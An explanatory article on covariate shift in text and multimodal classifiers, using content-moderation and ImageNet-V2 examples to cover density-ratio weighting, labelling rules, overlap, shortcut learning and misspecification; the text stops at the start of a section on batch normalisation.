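# Covariate shift in text and multimodal classifiers

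## What is covariate shift?

Covariate shift is a change in a classifier's inputs while the rule that assigns labels to those inputs stays the same. "Covariate" is the statistical term for an input variable. Covariate shift affects a spam filter when spammers change their wording, because the new messages still count as spam but no longer resemble the filter's training data. *Environment and Distribution Shift*, a chapter of the online textbook *Dive into Deep Learning*, gives an example in which a classifier learns to tell cats from dogs in photographs and then has to sort cartoons.

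A classifier is a function f that takes an input x, such as a comment or a captioned image, and returns a label f(x) from a list. A text classifier turns the text into a vector h(x), called its representation, and uses it to compute a score for each label. A large language model used as a classifier receives the text with a written instruction and generates the label. CLIP, which OpenAI released in 2021, and similar models turn the image and each label's name or description ("a photo of a dog") into vectors, and return the label whose vector is closest in direction to the image's.

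Some of these models return only a label. *Alignment Inertia* (2026), for instance, prompts a language model to answer only REMOVE or ALLOW. Others return a number, and the label depends on a cutoff. ShieldGemma, a safety classifier from Google, returns the probability that a text violates a written policy. *Policy Over Purpose* (2026) reports that adding a statement to the policy that reclaimed slurs are not violations lowered the probability for such uses by 0.13 on average. With a cutoff of 0.5, a drop of that size changes the label only for texts that had scored between 0.5 and 0.63.

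The source distribution, pₛ, is the distribution of the labelled data used to train a classifier f. The target distribution, pₜ, is the distribution of the inputs the classifier receives in use. A loss L(f(x), y) measures the error in predicting f(x) when the correct label is y, and is usually 0 for a right answer and 1 for a wrong one. The risk R(f) is the expected loss, meaning the average over all inputs and labels, weighted by how often each pair occurs. With the 0/1 loss, the risk is the probability of an error, and accuracy is one minus the risk. A classifier has one risk on the source and another on the target, and its developer normally measures only the source risk.

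The joint distribution p(x, y) gives the probability that an input x turns up and has label y. It splits into two factors:

p(x, y) = p(y|x) p(x)

The factor p(x) describes which inputs arrive, and p(y|x), the labelling rule, is the probability that an input x receives label y. Covariate shift is the case where the first factor changes and the second does not:

pₜ(x) ≠ pₛ(x), while pₜ(y|x) = pₛ(y|x)

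The term comes from the statistician Hidetoshi Shimodaira, who introduced it in *Improving predictive inference under covariate shift by weighting the log-likelihood function* (2000). He recalled coining it for the paper's title in the closing discussion of *Dataset Shift in Machine Learning* (2009), edited by Quiñonero-Candela, Sugiyama and colleagues. Survey statisticians had long known that the way one picks a sample changes its distribution, and covariate shift is a simple special case of this.

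Moreno-Torres, Raeder and colleagues (2012), in *A unifying view on dataset shift in classification*, collected the definitions of covariate shift then in use and found that some contradicted each other. One of the definitions required p(y|x) to change. They define covariate shift as above, but add the condition that the inputs determine the label and not the other way round.

### The labelling rule

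For most text and image classifiers, p(y|x) describes a labeling procedure. A comment counts as hateful because people who follow certain instructions would call it hateful, and p(y|x) is the probability that they do. In many sciences, p(y|x) instead describes nature, for example the chance that a person with certain habits develops a disease.

Such a procedure consists of annotators, the written guidelines they apply, and a method for turning several opinions into one label. In *The Enforcement and Feasibility of Hate Speech Moderation* (Tonneau, Thurgood and colleagues, 2026), three trained native speakers independently judged each of 540,000 tweets, sampled from a single day in September 2022, against Twitter's Hateful Conduct policy at the time. The annotators agreed only moderately at the boundary between hate and other speech. So for a borderline tweet, p(y|x) lies between 0 and 1,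 and a second panel could reach a different verdict under the same rule.

The way annotators' votes are combined affects the label. Suppose each of three annotators independently has a 60% chance of flagging a comment. If two votes are enough, the comment is labelled "hateful" with probability 0.648. If all three must agree, the probability is 0.216. A platform that switches from the first method to the second has changed its labelling rule, even though the guidelines and the annotators are the same.

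Images go through the same kind of procedure. When an image comes with text, the annotators have to judge the two together, since a harmless photograph and a harmless caption can be insulting when combined. The input x is then the image-text pair.

The labelling rule stays fixed if any input would have the same probability of receiving each label under the source and target labelling procedures. The annotators may change, as long as the new ones interpret the guidelines as the old ones did.

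### Label shift, concept shift and new classes

In label shift, the proportions of the labels change, but the inputs that carry each label look the same as before. In symbols, p(y) differs between source and target, and p(x|y) does not. *Learning under Target Shift* (2026) explains that the ratio between the two distributions then depends only on the label. Tonneau and colleagues estimated that 0.29% of tweets were hateful. If that share rose to 3% after a violent event, and the kinds of hateful and harmless tweets stayed the same, the ratio of target to source probability would be about 10.3 for each hateful tweet and about 0.97 for each harmless one.

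Label shift generally changes p(y|x) as well. If a kind of ambiguous tweet is ten times as common among hateful tweets as among other tweets, Bayes' rule gives such a tweet a 2.8% probability of being hateful when the base rate is 0.29%, and 23.6% when the base rate is 3%. So label shift and covariate shift cannot both hold exactly for ambiguous inputs. As D2L points out, both can hold when every input has one certain label.

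D2L suggests assuming covariate shift where the input causes the label, and label shift where the label causes the input. Annotators who see only a comment's text and always apply the same guidelines should give it the same label however much hate speech is in circulation, so covariate shift fits. If "spam" means that a message came from a network of fake accounts, the label causes the message, so label shift is the more natural assumption.

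Concept shift is a change in the labelling rule. *Case as Judge* (Lu, Li and colleagues, 2026) introduces a dataset of 50,000 multimodal posts from the Chinese platform RedNote, each labelled with one of four risk levels for content that sets men and women against each other. A policy change altered the labels of 10,000 of these posts, although their content was unchanged. A classifier that perfectly reproduced the old labels would therefore be wrong on one post in five.

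Small edits to a guideline can change a text's label. *CoPE* (2025) describes training data in which the same texts carry opposite labels because one version of a hate speech policy protects a certain group and another does not. This also happens outside moderation. In *Measuring Definition Sensitivity in LLM Annotation of Social Science Concepts* (2026), three language models all accepted a text under one database's definition of a demonstration, which requires at least three participants, and all rejected it under another's.

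A new class may also appear. If a comment filter has only the labels "harassment", "spam" and "acceptable", and the platform adds a rule against posts that use AI to impersonate a real person, the filter gets every such post wrong because it cannot return a label that is not on its list. Lu and colleagues count new labels among the ordinary effects of a policy change. In a related case, the guidelines already contain a class but the source data have no example of it. A zero-shot classifier, which assigns labels from their names or descriptions without labelled examples of the task, can return the new label once it is added to the list, but may still not recognise the posts it covers.

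### The density ratio and the weighted risk

Because covariate shift leaves the labelling rule alone, one can describe the whole change with a single function of the input. The density ratio, or importance weight, is

w(x) = pₜ(x) / pₛ(x)

An input three times as common in the target as in the source has a weight of 3, and an input half as common has a weight of 0.5. The weights average 1 over the source distribution.

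The ratio w(x) is defined only where the source probability is above zero. The overlap condition requires that every input possible in the target is also possible in the source. Sugiyama, Suzuki and colleagues (2008), in *Direct importance estimation for covariate shift adaptation*, assume that the source density is positive everywhere. Even then, w(x) may have no upper limit, a problem that *Unbounded Density Ratio Estimation and Its Application to Covariate Shift Adaptation* (2026) addresses.

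Overlap helps less with text and images than the definition suggests. The learning theorist Shai Ben-David objected in the volume by Quiñonero-Candela and colleagues that when the space of possible inputs is very large, the same input will hardly ever occur in both samples. Almost any pattern of labels is then consistent with covariate shift. For example, a single fixed labelling rule could give all the source examples one label and all the target examples the other. Ben-David concluded that the covariate shift assumption is "practically vacuous" unless one also restricts the labelling rule, for instance by supposing that similar inputs tend to have similar labels. This criticism is fair, and practical methods do rely on some supposition of this kind, usually by comparing representations h(x) instead of the raw inputs.

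With a fixed labelling rule and overlap, the risk on the target equals a weighted risk on the source. The derivation takes four lines, in which Σ means a sum over all inputs x and labels y:

Rₜ(f) = Σ pₜ(x, y) L(f(x), y)

= Σ p(y|x) pₜ(x) L(f(x), y)

= Σ p(y|x) pₛ(x) w(x) L(f(x), y)

= the source average of w(x) L(f(x), y)

The second line splits the joint distribution into p(y|x) and pₜ(x), and p(y|x) needs no subscript because under covariate shift it is the same in the source and the target. The third line replaces pₜ(x) with pₛ(x) w(x), which requires overlap. The last line follows because p(y|x) pₛ(x) is the joint distribution of the source. *Model Transferability With Responsive Decision Subjects* (2021) calls this step "a classic trick". *Double Debiased Covariate Shift Adaptation Robust to Density-Ratio Estimation* (2023) credits it to Shimodaira, who wrote that the weighting was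 not his paper's main contribution. Survey statisticians already used the same idea when they weighted each respondent by the inverse of the chance of selection.

A comment filter illustrates the identity. Suppose the filter correctly classifies 95% of plain comments and 60% of coded ones, which use altered spellings, emoji or in-group phrases. In the source data, 90% of comments are plain. Users then change their habits, and only half of comments are plain.

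| Comments | Filter's accuracy | Share in source | Share in target | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 95% | 90% | 50% | 0.5 / 0.9 = 0.556 |
| Coded | 60% | 10% | 50% | 0.5 / 0.1 = 5 |

The filter's accuracy is 0.9 × 95% + 0.1 × 60% = 91.5% on the source and 0.5 × 95% + 0.5 × 60% = 77.5% on the target. Its risk rises from 8.5% to 22.5%, although no comment's label has changed and the filter's accuracy on each kind of comment is the same.

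The platform can find the second figure without labelling any new comments. Of 1,000 labelled source comments, 900 are plain, and the filter gets 855 of them right. The other 100 are coded, and it gets 60 right. Weighting the correct plain comments by 0.556 and the correct coded ones by 5 gives 475 + 300 = 775 out of 1,000, or 77.5%. This calculation assumes that the mix of comments within each group has not changed, so one weight works for the whole group.

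Large weights make the estimate less certain. The 100 coded comments now account for half of the estimate, and the accuracy measured on so few has a standard error of about 5 percentage points. The estimate of 77.5% therefore has a standard error of about 2.5 points. If the source data had contained no coded comments, there would have been none to reweight, and the labelled data would have provided no evidence about half of the new stream.

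The example is also easier than real cases because the two groups and their shares are known. For real texts and images, one has to estimate w(x) from unlabelled samples of both distributions, often by training a second classifier to tell source inputs from target inputs. The same weights can be used when training the filter, so that errors on coded comments count for more.

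## How can one tell whether the labelling rule stayed fixed?

Covariate shift assumes that the labelling rule is the same in the source and the target, and unlabelled inputs cannot test this. A platform that collects a million new comments without labelling them can learn a lot about pₜ(x) but nothing about pₜ(y|x). *Estimating and Explaining Model Performance When Both Covariates and Labels Shift* (2022) describes the extreme case, in which the source and target inputs have the same distribution. A method that uses only the inputs then detects no change, although the target labels could be anything.

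The problem remains when the inputs visibly change. Suppose a filter flags every comment that contains a slur. In the source, 20% of comments contain one. Of these, 60% are hateful, as are 10% of the other comments. In the target, 40% of comments contain a slur. Covariate shift and label shift can both explain the increase, but they imply different accuracies:

| | Hateful, among comments with a slur | Hateful, among other comments | Hateful overall | Filter's accuracy |
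|---|---|---|---|---|
| Source | 60% | 10% | 20% | 84% |
| Target under covariate shift | 60% | 10% | 30% | 78% |
| Target under label shift | 90% | 40% | 60% | 72% |

Under label shift, 60% of hateful comments and 10% of harmless ones still contain a slur, but hateful comments have become three times as common. Covariate shift can produce identical unlabelled data. *Leveraging Unlabeled Data to Predict Out-of-Distribution Performance* (2022) proves more generally that nobody can estimate target accuracy from unlabelled data without assumptions about the shift, and that no single method works for every kind of shift.

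*Fairness Violations and Mitigation under Covariate Shift* (2019) compares assumptions such as a fixed labelling rule to the assumption of no unmeasured confounding in causal inference, which holds that no unrecorded factor affects both the treatment and the outcome. In both cases the data needed to test the assumption are missing, so the analyst must rely on background knowledge.

### What a small labelled sample can show

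A few labels can distinguish between the two explanations in the table. If the platform labels 200 random target comments, about 80 will contain a slur. About 48 of those would be hateful under covariate shift, compared with about 72 under label shift. The standard error of the measured hateful share is about 5.5 percentage points, far less than the 30-point difference between the predictions.

Detecting small changes in the rule takes many more labels. The platform would need about 760 comments with a slur, or 1,900 target comments in all, to have an 80% chance of detecting a fall from 60% to 55% at the usual 5% significance level.

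To tell whether the labelling rule stayed fixed, one has to compare the labels of similar inputs in the training and test data. For free text, one can find similar comments by sorting them into groups or comparing their representations. A fall in accuracy is not enough to show that the rule changed, since accuracy can also fall under covariate shift.

A more direct test is to have the current annotators relabel some of the source data, without telling them which items are old. The inputs are the same, so only the labelling procedure can differ. In the RedNote dataset, where a policy change altered one label in five, relabelling 100 old posts would have turned up about 20 changes. The platform needs to know how often two panels of annotators disagree under the same guidelines, or it will mistake ordinary disagreement for a new rule. Relabelling source data cannot show whether the rule changed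 for kinds of input that appear only in the target.

### Whether the text or the label came first

Without labels, the best evidence is how the data came about. Jin, von Kügelgen and colleagues (2021), in *Causal Direction of Data Collection Matters*, call a task causal if someone produced the label from an existing input, and anticausal if the label came first and gave rise to the input. Most content moderation is causal, because annotators judge comments that already exist. Predicting a reviewer's sentiment is anticausal, because the opinion led to the review, and so is predicting an author's attributes, such as age. One can check the direction by imagining a change to the label and then to the input. A different opinion would have produced a different review, but editing the review afterwards would not change the opinion.

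D2L suggests assuming covariate shift in causal tasks. The argument for this rests on the principle of independent causal mechanisms, under which the process that generates the cause and the process that turns it into the effect carry no information about each other, so one can change while the other stays the same. For example, the people who write comments are not the annotators who judge them, so writers can take up new slang without any change in how annotators apply the guidelines.

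In an anticausal task, p(x|y), the way people with a given opinion write, is more likely to stay fixed than p(y|x). If a faulty batch angers more buyers, an ambiguous review such as "Well, that was an experience" becomes more likely to be negative, just as ambiguous tweets became more likely to be hateful when hate speech spread.

*Invariant and Transportable Representations for Anti-Causal Domain Shifts* (Jiang and Veitch, 2022) describes another way p(y|x) can change. In the paper's model, a hidden factor influences both the label and some features of the input, and only the distribution of that factor differs between source and target. For example, the holiday season may bring both more reviews that mention gifts and more satisfied reviewers. A classifier trained on a full year of reviews would learn that "gift" signals a good review, but the association would disappear among reviews written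 in spring.

Some tasks can be causal or anticausal, depending on how the labels were collected. If customers choose "lost card" from a menu and then describe their problem, intent classification is anticausal. If staff read the messages later and assign an intent to each, it is causal. Datasets often mix the two without recording which examples are which, and Jin and colleagues recommend that dataset builders note the direction.

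Whether a task is causal or anticausal can also be a matter of judgement. *Disentangling Spurious Correlations* (Grunenwald, Crabbé and colleagues, 2026) treats predicting a news article's topic as causal, because the content determines the category, and predicting a film's genre from its plot description as anticausal. But a newspaper may assign a story to its sports desk before anyone writes it, which would make predicting the story's topic anticausal too.

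Even when annotators label existing text by a fixed rule, a developer's choice of training examples can break the covariate shift assumption by changing p(y|x) in the dataset. Hateful comments are rare, so a developer might keep every comment labelled hateful and only 1% of the rest. A comment that annotators would call hateful 20% of the time would then be labelled hateful 96% of the time in the training data.

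### How well the causal argument predicts results

Jin and colleagues tested the argument with a meta-study of published work on domain adaptation, in which developers adapt a model trained on a large labelled source to a target with few labels. Adaptation should work better when the labelling rule carries over. It improved on an unadapted model by a mean of 5.18 points across 22 causal tasks and 1.26 points across 11 anticausal ones (p = 0.023).

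This is modest support. The standard deviation for the causal tasks was 6.57 points, more than their mean gain, so a task's direction is a poor predictor of the gain from adaptation in any one case. Jin and colleagues note that selection bias and unequal research effort across tasks may have exaggerated the difference. The study covers only supervised adaptation, which uses labelled target data. Such data can teach a model a new labelling rule, so a gain does not prove that the old rule still held. The causal category also includes tasks such as summarisation and parsing, which are quite different from classifying comments.

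They found the opposite pattern for semi-supervised learning, which adds unlabelled inputs to the training data. The mean gain was 0.04 points over 55 causal tasks and 1.70 points over 50 anticausal ones. This also fits the principle, because if the inputs carry no information about the labelling rule, more unlabelled inputs should not help a model learn it.

The causal direction matters less when every input has one certain label, because a change in the share of hateful comments then does not change p(y|x), and covariate shift and label shift can both hold. If hateful users switch from open slurs to coded ones, label shift no longer holds, though covariate shift still can. For moderation, the causal direction therefore matters most for borderline comments, on which annotators disagree.

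### When the rule is fixed for the text but not for the representation

A labelling rule that is fixed for x can still change for the representation h(x). Suppose a model drops emoji before it processes a comment. "Great work" followed by a smile is praise and "Great work" followed by an eye-roll is an insult, but both become the same vector. If 10% of these comments have the eye-roll in the source and 50% have it in the target, the probability that the vector belongs to an insult rises from 10% to 50%, even though the label of each full comment has not changed.

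p(y|h) is the average of p(y|x) over all inputs with representation h, weighted by how common each input is. It stays fixed if h(x) keeps everything the label depends on, or if the mix of inputs that map to each vector does not change.

The probability of a label given the text can also change when the label depends on facts outside the text. For example, a moderator may allow a reclaimed slur from a member of the group it targets but remove it when anyone else uses it. If the classifier's only input is the text, the probability that such a comment breaks the rules depends on who is writing, so it changes when the community changes. One can bound the resulting error only by making an assumption about how strongly the missing fact affects the label.

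Cai, Namkoong and Yadlowsky (2023), in *Diagnosing Model Performance Under Distribution Shift*, used US census data to show that a change in an input the model doesn't receive can look like a change in the labelling rule. They trained a model in West Virginia to predict whether a person has a job, and left education out of the inputs. The model was 70% accurate in West Virginia and 61% accurate in Maryland, where people tend to be more educated. When they added education and retrained on West Virginia data, accuracy in Maryland rose to 70%.

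### Splitting an accuracy drop

With some labelled target data, one can estimate how much of a drop comes from the inputs and how much from the labels. The difficulty is that the labels are comparable only on inputs that occur in both distributions. Cai and colleagues therefore define a shared distribution, which is high only where source and target are both high:

s(x) ∝ pₛ(x) pₜ(x) / (pₛ(x) + pₜ(x))

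Source and target can be compared on the inputs they share by training a second classifier to separate source inputs from target inputs, as for the density ratio. With equal numbers of each, every source example gets a weight proportional to the estimated probability that it came from the target, and every target example gets a weight proportional to the estimated probability that it came from the source. This gives the most weight overall to inputs that could have come from either. The original classifier's accuracy can then be measured on the source data, the weighted source data, the weighted target data and the target data, in that order. The differences between successive accuracies add up to the whole drop.

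Suppose that, in the earlier comment filter example, the mix of plain and coded comments has changed and the platform has also changed its guidelines on some coded phrases, so the filter is now right on 50% of coded comments instead of 60%.

| Mix of comments | Labels | Filter's accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Source (90% plain) | Source | 91.5% |
| Shared (79% plain) | Source | 87.8% |
| Shared (79% plain) | Target | 85.7% |
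| Target (50% plain) | Target | 72.5% |

Accuracy fell by 19 points. The label change, between the two middle rows, accounts for 2.1 points, and the two input changes account for the other 16.9.

These shares depend on the method. *Who experiences large model decay and why?* (Singh, Xia and colleagues, 2025) starts from a simpler split, which first changes the inputs from source to target and then the labels. This split assigns 14 points to the inputs and 5 to the labels. The new guidelines affect only coded comments, which make up half of the target but only a fifth of the shared distribution, so the method of Cai and colleagues attributes most of the resulting loss in performance to the inputs. The simpler split needs source data that cover the whole target, and its weights can become very large. Where the data allow, it is the better choice for a developer who wants to know how much the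 new guidelines reduce performance in use.

Cai and colleagues also applied their split to a representation, h(x), learned by a Domain Adversarial Neural Network (DANN). This method trains a model so that its representations of source and target inputs are hard to tell apart. They used satellite images from before 2013 as the source and images from 2016 onwards as the target. DANN reduced the loss due to a shift in h(x) but increased the loss due to a change in p(y|h(x)), the labelling rule given the representation. It did no better on the target than a model with standard training.

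### A test on online comments

Singh and colleagues replace the estimate with hypothesis tests, and look at subgroups instead of averages. One test checks whether any sizeable subgroup lost accuracy because of covariate shift, and another checks whether any lost accuracy because the outcome rule p(y|x) changed. The procedure uses half the data to find the worst-affected subgroup and the other half to test it.

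They tried it on CivilComments, a benchmark of online comments labelled for toxicity. The classifier, a small language model called DistilBERT, was 1.3 points less accurate on comments that mention women than on the others. The test found evidence that covariate shift had lowered accuracy by more than 5 points in at least one subgroup (p = 0.00, to two decimals), but no evidence that the labelling rule had changed (p = 0.83). In the affected subgroup, comments that mentioned women tended to be more about politics, race and identity.

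The rule may have changed despite the high p-value. In a simulation where the outcome rule had changed within a subgroup, the test detected the change in only 56% of runs. The test also used the model's representations, so it checked p(y|h(x)) rather than p(y|x). Both groups of comments came from a single dataset, so a fixed rule was likely from the start. A comparison across a change of platform or guidelines would be a more demanding check.

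### ImageNet-V2

The replication of ImageNet, a benchmark of photographs in 1,000 classes, shows how collecting labels can change the inputs. For *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?* (2019), Recht, Roelofs and colleagues built a new test set, ImageNet-V2, by repeating the original procedure as closely as they could. They collected candidate images from Flickr, the photo-sharing site the original builders had used, and showed them in grids to workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online tasks. The workers picked the images that showed a given class. Recht and colleagues then sampled ten images per class so that the selection frequencies (the share of workers who picked each image) matched those of the original test set.

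Accuracy fell by 11 to 14 points. The best model dropped from 82.9% to 72.2%. The result depended heavily on how they sampled from the candidates:

| Sampling rule | Average selection frequency | Average change in accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Match the original frequencies | 0.73 | −11.8 points |
| Frequency of at least 0.7 | 0.85 | −3.2 points |
| Ten most often selected per class | 0.93 | +2.1 points |

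Recht and colleagues drew all three sets from the same source, used the same annotation process, and removed wrongly labelled images by hand. The choice of images alone changed accuracy by 14 points.

*Identifying Statistical Bias in Dataset Replication* (Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues, 2020) traced most of the accuracy drop from ImageNet to ImageNet-v2 to noise in the selection frequencies, the fractions of workers who judged that an image matched its label. With about ten workers per image, the measured frequency is a rough estimate of the true one. Suppose every image has a true frequency of either 0.9 or 0.6, and 8 of 10 workers select an image. If 80% of the original images are of the clearer kind, an original image with this score has an expected true frequency of 0.86. If only 20% of the Flickr candidates are of the clearer kind, a candidate with the same score has an expected true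 frequency of 0.69. Matching the measured scores therefore makes the images in the new test set less clear, on average, than the originals.

Engstrom and colleagues showed images from both test sets to the same workers, mixed in the same grids, with 40 workers per image. Because the workers and instructions were the same, any difference between the sets had to come from the images. The average selection frequency was 85.2% for the original images and 80.7% for the new ones, whereas Recht and colleagues had measured 71% and 73%. After correcting for this difference, Engstrom and colleagues estimated that it explained 8.1 points of an average accuracy drop of 11.7, leaving 3.6 ± 1.5 points.

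The labelling process itself changed the inputs, and this caused most of the drop. A change in the labelling rule may explain part of the rest. Engstrom and colleagues point out that workers may have judged images by slightly different criteria in the two periods. The original images passed both sets of criteria, but the new ones passed only the later set.

Images with several correct labels complicate the comparison further. *Leveraging Human-Machine Interactions for Computer Vision Dataset Quality Enhancement* (2024) reports that 23.85% of ImageNet-V2 images have two valid labels and 24.03% have more than two. The benchmark accepts only one, so a model that names another object in the picture counts as wrong. In *The Impact of the Single-Label Assumption in Image Recognition Benchmarking*, Anzaku, Mousavi and colleagues (2024) gave 315 models credit for every valid label and found a much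 smaller gap between the two test sets. This effect probably overlaps with that of selection frequency, since workers may hesitate over a picture that shows several objects, so one cannot simply add the two.

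## Why do classifiers fail when only the inputs change?

The comment filter in the earlier example lost 14 points of accuracy because it did badly on coded comments, and those became more common. If plain comments had become more common instead, its accuracy would have risen. Covariate shift lowers accuracy when it increases the share of inputs that a classifier handles badly, and a classifier can handle inputs badly for several reasons.

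### What changes the inputs

New users, topics and platforms change the text that a classifier receives. *A theory of learning from different domains* (Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues, 2010) gives the example of a spam filter trained on current users' mail and then used for a new user. People mostly agree on what spam is, but each person receives different mail. Labelled text also tends to come from a few genres, partly because labelling is expensive.

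Dialect, slang and current events change the vocabulary. Length also matters because DistilBERT reads at most 512 tokens (words or pieces of words), so it never receives an insult at the end of a very long post. Users may switch to another language or mix two. Posts written or polished by a language model tend to have fewer spelling mistakes and a more uniform style than comments people typed themselves.

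Images can vary with the medical scanner, the lighting, dirt on the camera or rare weather such as sandstorms (Schneider, Rusak and colleagues, 2020, *Improving robustness against common corruptions by covariate shift adaptation*). Their style can also change, as in the benchmark ImageNet-R, which consists of 30,000 artistic renditions of 200 ImageNet classes.

These changes often happen together, and some also involve a new labelling rule. A company that moves its filter from short posts to a discussion forum gets new topics, longer texts and perhaps new guidelines.

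### A model class that is too simple

A model class is the set of classifiers from which training can choose. It is misspecified if it does not contain the true labelling rule. Suppose the input is a single number x between 0 and 4, and the true label is positive when x lies between 1 and 3. The model can use only one threshold, so it can call everything above some point positive, or everything below it. In the source, 95% of inputs lie uniformly between 0 and 2, and 5% between 2 and 4. In the target, 5% lie between 0 and 2, and 95% between 2 and 4.

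| Classifier | Accuracy on source | Accuracy on target |
|---|---|---|
| Positive above 1 | 97.5% | 52.5% |
| Positive below 3 | 52.5% | 97.5% |
| Positive between 1 and 3 | 100% | 100% |

Training on the source gives the cut "positive above 1", which has the lowest source error of any single cut. It misclassifies only the inputs between 3 and 4, which make up 2.5% of the source but 47.5% of the target. A single cut has to misclassify one end of the line, and the best cut misclassifies the end with fewer inputs. Density-ratio weights, which are 1/19 below 2 and 19 above it, would correct this by making the weighted source error 47.5% for "positive above 1" and 2.5% for "positive below 3". A model that can learn an interval needs no correction, because the same interval is best for both distributions.

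The same thing can happen with words. Suppose a sentiment classifier gives each word a score and adds the scores up. It needs a negative score for "not" to get "good" and "not good" right, but a positive score to get "bad" and "not bad" right, so it must get at least one of the four phrases wrong. If "not bad" is rare in the source, the best classifier will probably misclassify that phrase and lose accuracy on a platform where people write it often.

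If a model class is misspecified, meaning it does not contain the true rule, standard training approaches the member of the class that best approximates that rule on the source inputs. That member may approximate the rule badly on the target inputs. If the class does contain the true rule, that rule is the best choice for every input distribution. *When is Importance Weighting Correction Needed for Covariate Shift Adaptation?* (Gogolashvili, Zecchin and colleagues, 2023) traces this general result to Shimodaira.

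Large neural networks can represent far more rules than a single cut, but flexible models can be misspecified too. A class of smooth functions does not contain a rule that jumps from one label to the other. Gogolashvili and colleagues proved that when kernel ridge regression, a flexible method that predicts from an input's similarity to the training inputs, is misspecified, it still converges to the best approximation for the source unless the data are weighted. A larger class can come closer to the true rule, which reduces the problem, but Sugiyama and colleagues warn that overly complex models have very large variance, meaning that their predictions depend heavily on which examples were in the training sample. Even in a large language model, a developer who trains only the last layer is choosing among simple functions of the representation h(x).

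### Too few relevant examples

Even if the model class contains the true rule, the source may have too few examples of the kind that matters in the target. Ge, Tang and colleagues (2023), in *Maximum Likelihood Estimation is All You Need for Well-Specified Covariate Shift*, worked out how much this costs. Maximum likelihood picks the parameters that make the observed source labels most probable, and it is the standard way to train a classifier. The loss is the log loss, minus the logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the correct label. The excess risk is the amount by which the trained model's average log loss on the target exceeds that of the true rule. For a large enough sample, it is of the order of

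Tr(Iₜ Iₛ⁻¹) / n

Here n is the number of labelled source examples. Iₛ is the Fisher information on the source, a matrix that measures how precisely source examples determine the model's parameters. Its inverse, Iₛ⁻¹, describes the uncertainty in the estimated parameters. Iₜ is the Fisher information on the target, and measures how much an error in each parameter increases the loss on the target. Tr, the trace, is the sum of a matrix's diagonal entries. The trace of the product is therefore large when the target depends heavily on parameters about which the source gives little information. Without a shift, Iₛ and Iₜ are equal, so the trace is the number of parameters.

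In the comment filter example, suppose the model has one parameter for plain comments and one for coded comments, each of which sets the probability that such a comment is hateful. Coded comments make up 10% of the source and 50% of the target. The trace is then 0.5/0.9 + 0.5/0.1 = 5.6, compared with 2 without the shift, so the platform needs about 2.8 times as many labelled comments to reach the same excess risk. If only 1% of source comments were coded, the trace would be 50.5 and the platform would need about 25 times as many.

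Ge and colleagues also proved that no other method, including those that weight the source data, can beat plain maximum likelihood here by more than a constant factor. Weighting doesn't help in the two-parameter model because only coded comments affect the parameter for coded comments, so counting each of them five times doesn't change its best value. Weighting can do better when the model is misspecified, as in the interval example, where it leads to the right cut and plain maximum likelihood does not.

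The theorem helps explain why rare inputs cause trouble, but it applies to neural networks only by analogy. It concerns log loss, not accuracy, and its main version assumes that the training loss has a single minimum, which is generally not true of deep networks. The constants in its upper and lower bounds are also far apart. Ge and colleagues argue that large models are flexible enough to be approximately well specified.

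If the source contains no coded comments, Iₛ has no inverse, and no amount of source data will determine the missing parameter. A model that uses the same parameters for both kinds of comment could still learn them from plain ones. This is why a classifier can sometimes do well on inputs absent from its training data.

### Overlap in high dimensions

Overlap becomes harder to satisfy as the number of features grows. Suppose a comment has 1,000 independent yes-or-no features, such as whether a certain word occurs, and each is present in 50% of source comments and 55% of target comments. A single feature hardly separates the two, since its density ratio is 1.1 when present and 0.9 when absent. But the ratios multiply, so a typical target comment is about 150 times as probable in the target as in the source. With 2,000 features, it is about 22,000 times as probable. Every comment remains possible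 in both distributions, but the source sample will contain almost no comments typical of the target.

D'Amour, Ding and colleagues (2017) proved general limits of this kind in *Overlap in observational studies with high-dimensional covariates*. They compared treated and untreated people, but the mathematics is the same for target and source. For a mixture with equal numbers of source and target inputs, their condition, strict overlap, requires the probability that any given input came from the target to lie between η and 1 − η, for some fixed η above 0. With η = 0.05, the density ratio stays between 1/19 and 19, as in the interval example.

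Strict overlap then implies that no classifier can tell source from target inputs with more than 95% accuracy. If a platform can train a classifier that separates last year's comments from this year's with 99% accuracy, strict overlap fails. Strict overlap also limits how far apart the source and target means of the features can be. If the features are independent and have a variance of 1, the average gap between these means is at most 4.13/√p, where p is the number of features. For the 768 numbers in a DistilBERT representation, the limit is 0.15 standard deviations. Strong correlations between features loosen it.

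Overlap can hold in high dimensions if the change depends only on a simple summary of the input, such as its topic. If a platform gets more comments about sport and fewer about politics, but the mix of comments within each topic stays the same, overlap in topics is enough.

Poor overlap between source and target inputs harms a classifier when several rules fit the source equally well but disagree on the target. Poor overlap does not by itself make a classifier wrong, because many features distinguish source from target without affecting the label, as Johansson, Sontag and Ranganath (2019) note in *Support and Invertibility in Domain-Invariant Representations*.

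### Shortcuts

*Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen et al., 2020) defines shortcuts as decision rules that do well on standard benchmarks but fail under harder conditions, such as real use. A film review classifier might learn that an actor's name signals a good review, because the actor's films in the training data were mostly good.

An example by Johansson and colleagues shows why a shortcut can be impossible to detect without target labels. Each input has two features, and in both source and target the label is positive exactly when the second is above zero. In the source, the features always have opposite signs, so a classifier can get every label right from either one. In the target, the signs always match, so a classifier that relies on the first feature gets every label wrong. Unlabelled target inputs would show that the signs now match, but not which feature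 determines the label.

Grunenwald and colleagues inserted the name Morgan Freeman mostly into positive film reviews and Adam Sandler mostly into negative ones, then trained a classifier on top of a fixed DistilBERT model. Its accuracy was 75.9% on unaltered reviews, 87.0% when the inserted name appeared with its usual sentiment and 57.4% when it appeared with the opposite one. A reader can usually tell whether a review is favourable whichever actor it names, so this is close to pure covariate shift.

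Shortcuts reduce accuracy more when the legitimate evidence is weak. In a second experiment, the classifier had to use short biographies to tell two professions apart. In training, most people in each profession had the gender typical of it, and in the test none did. Average accuracy was 28.3% for the five pairs of professions with the most similar biographies, such as attorney and paralegal, and 58.4% for the five most different pairs. Grunenwald and colleagues had added 25% label noise, which probably made the classifier rely more on gender.

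Some of the larger drops in accuracy go beyond covariate shift. In one test on book reviews, researchers made 20% of the labels wrong, then inserted a token that usually matched the resulting label. Because the token carried information about the wrong labels that the review did not, reversing the match between token and label also changed p(y|x). Accuracy fell from 81.4% to 11.7%, a drop that combines covariate shift with concept shift.

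### Corrupted images

Noise, blur or fog can change the values inside a network even when a person can still easily recognise the image. Many image networks use batch normalisation, which records the mean and variance of each internal feature during training. In use, the network subtracts the recorded mean and divides by the recorded standard deviation, so that the next layer receives values with mean 0 and variance 1.

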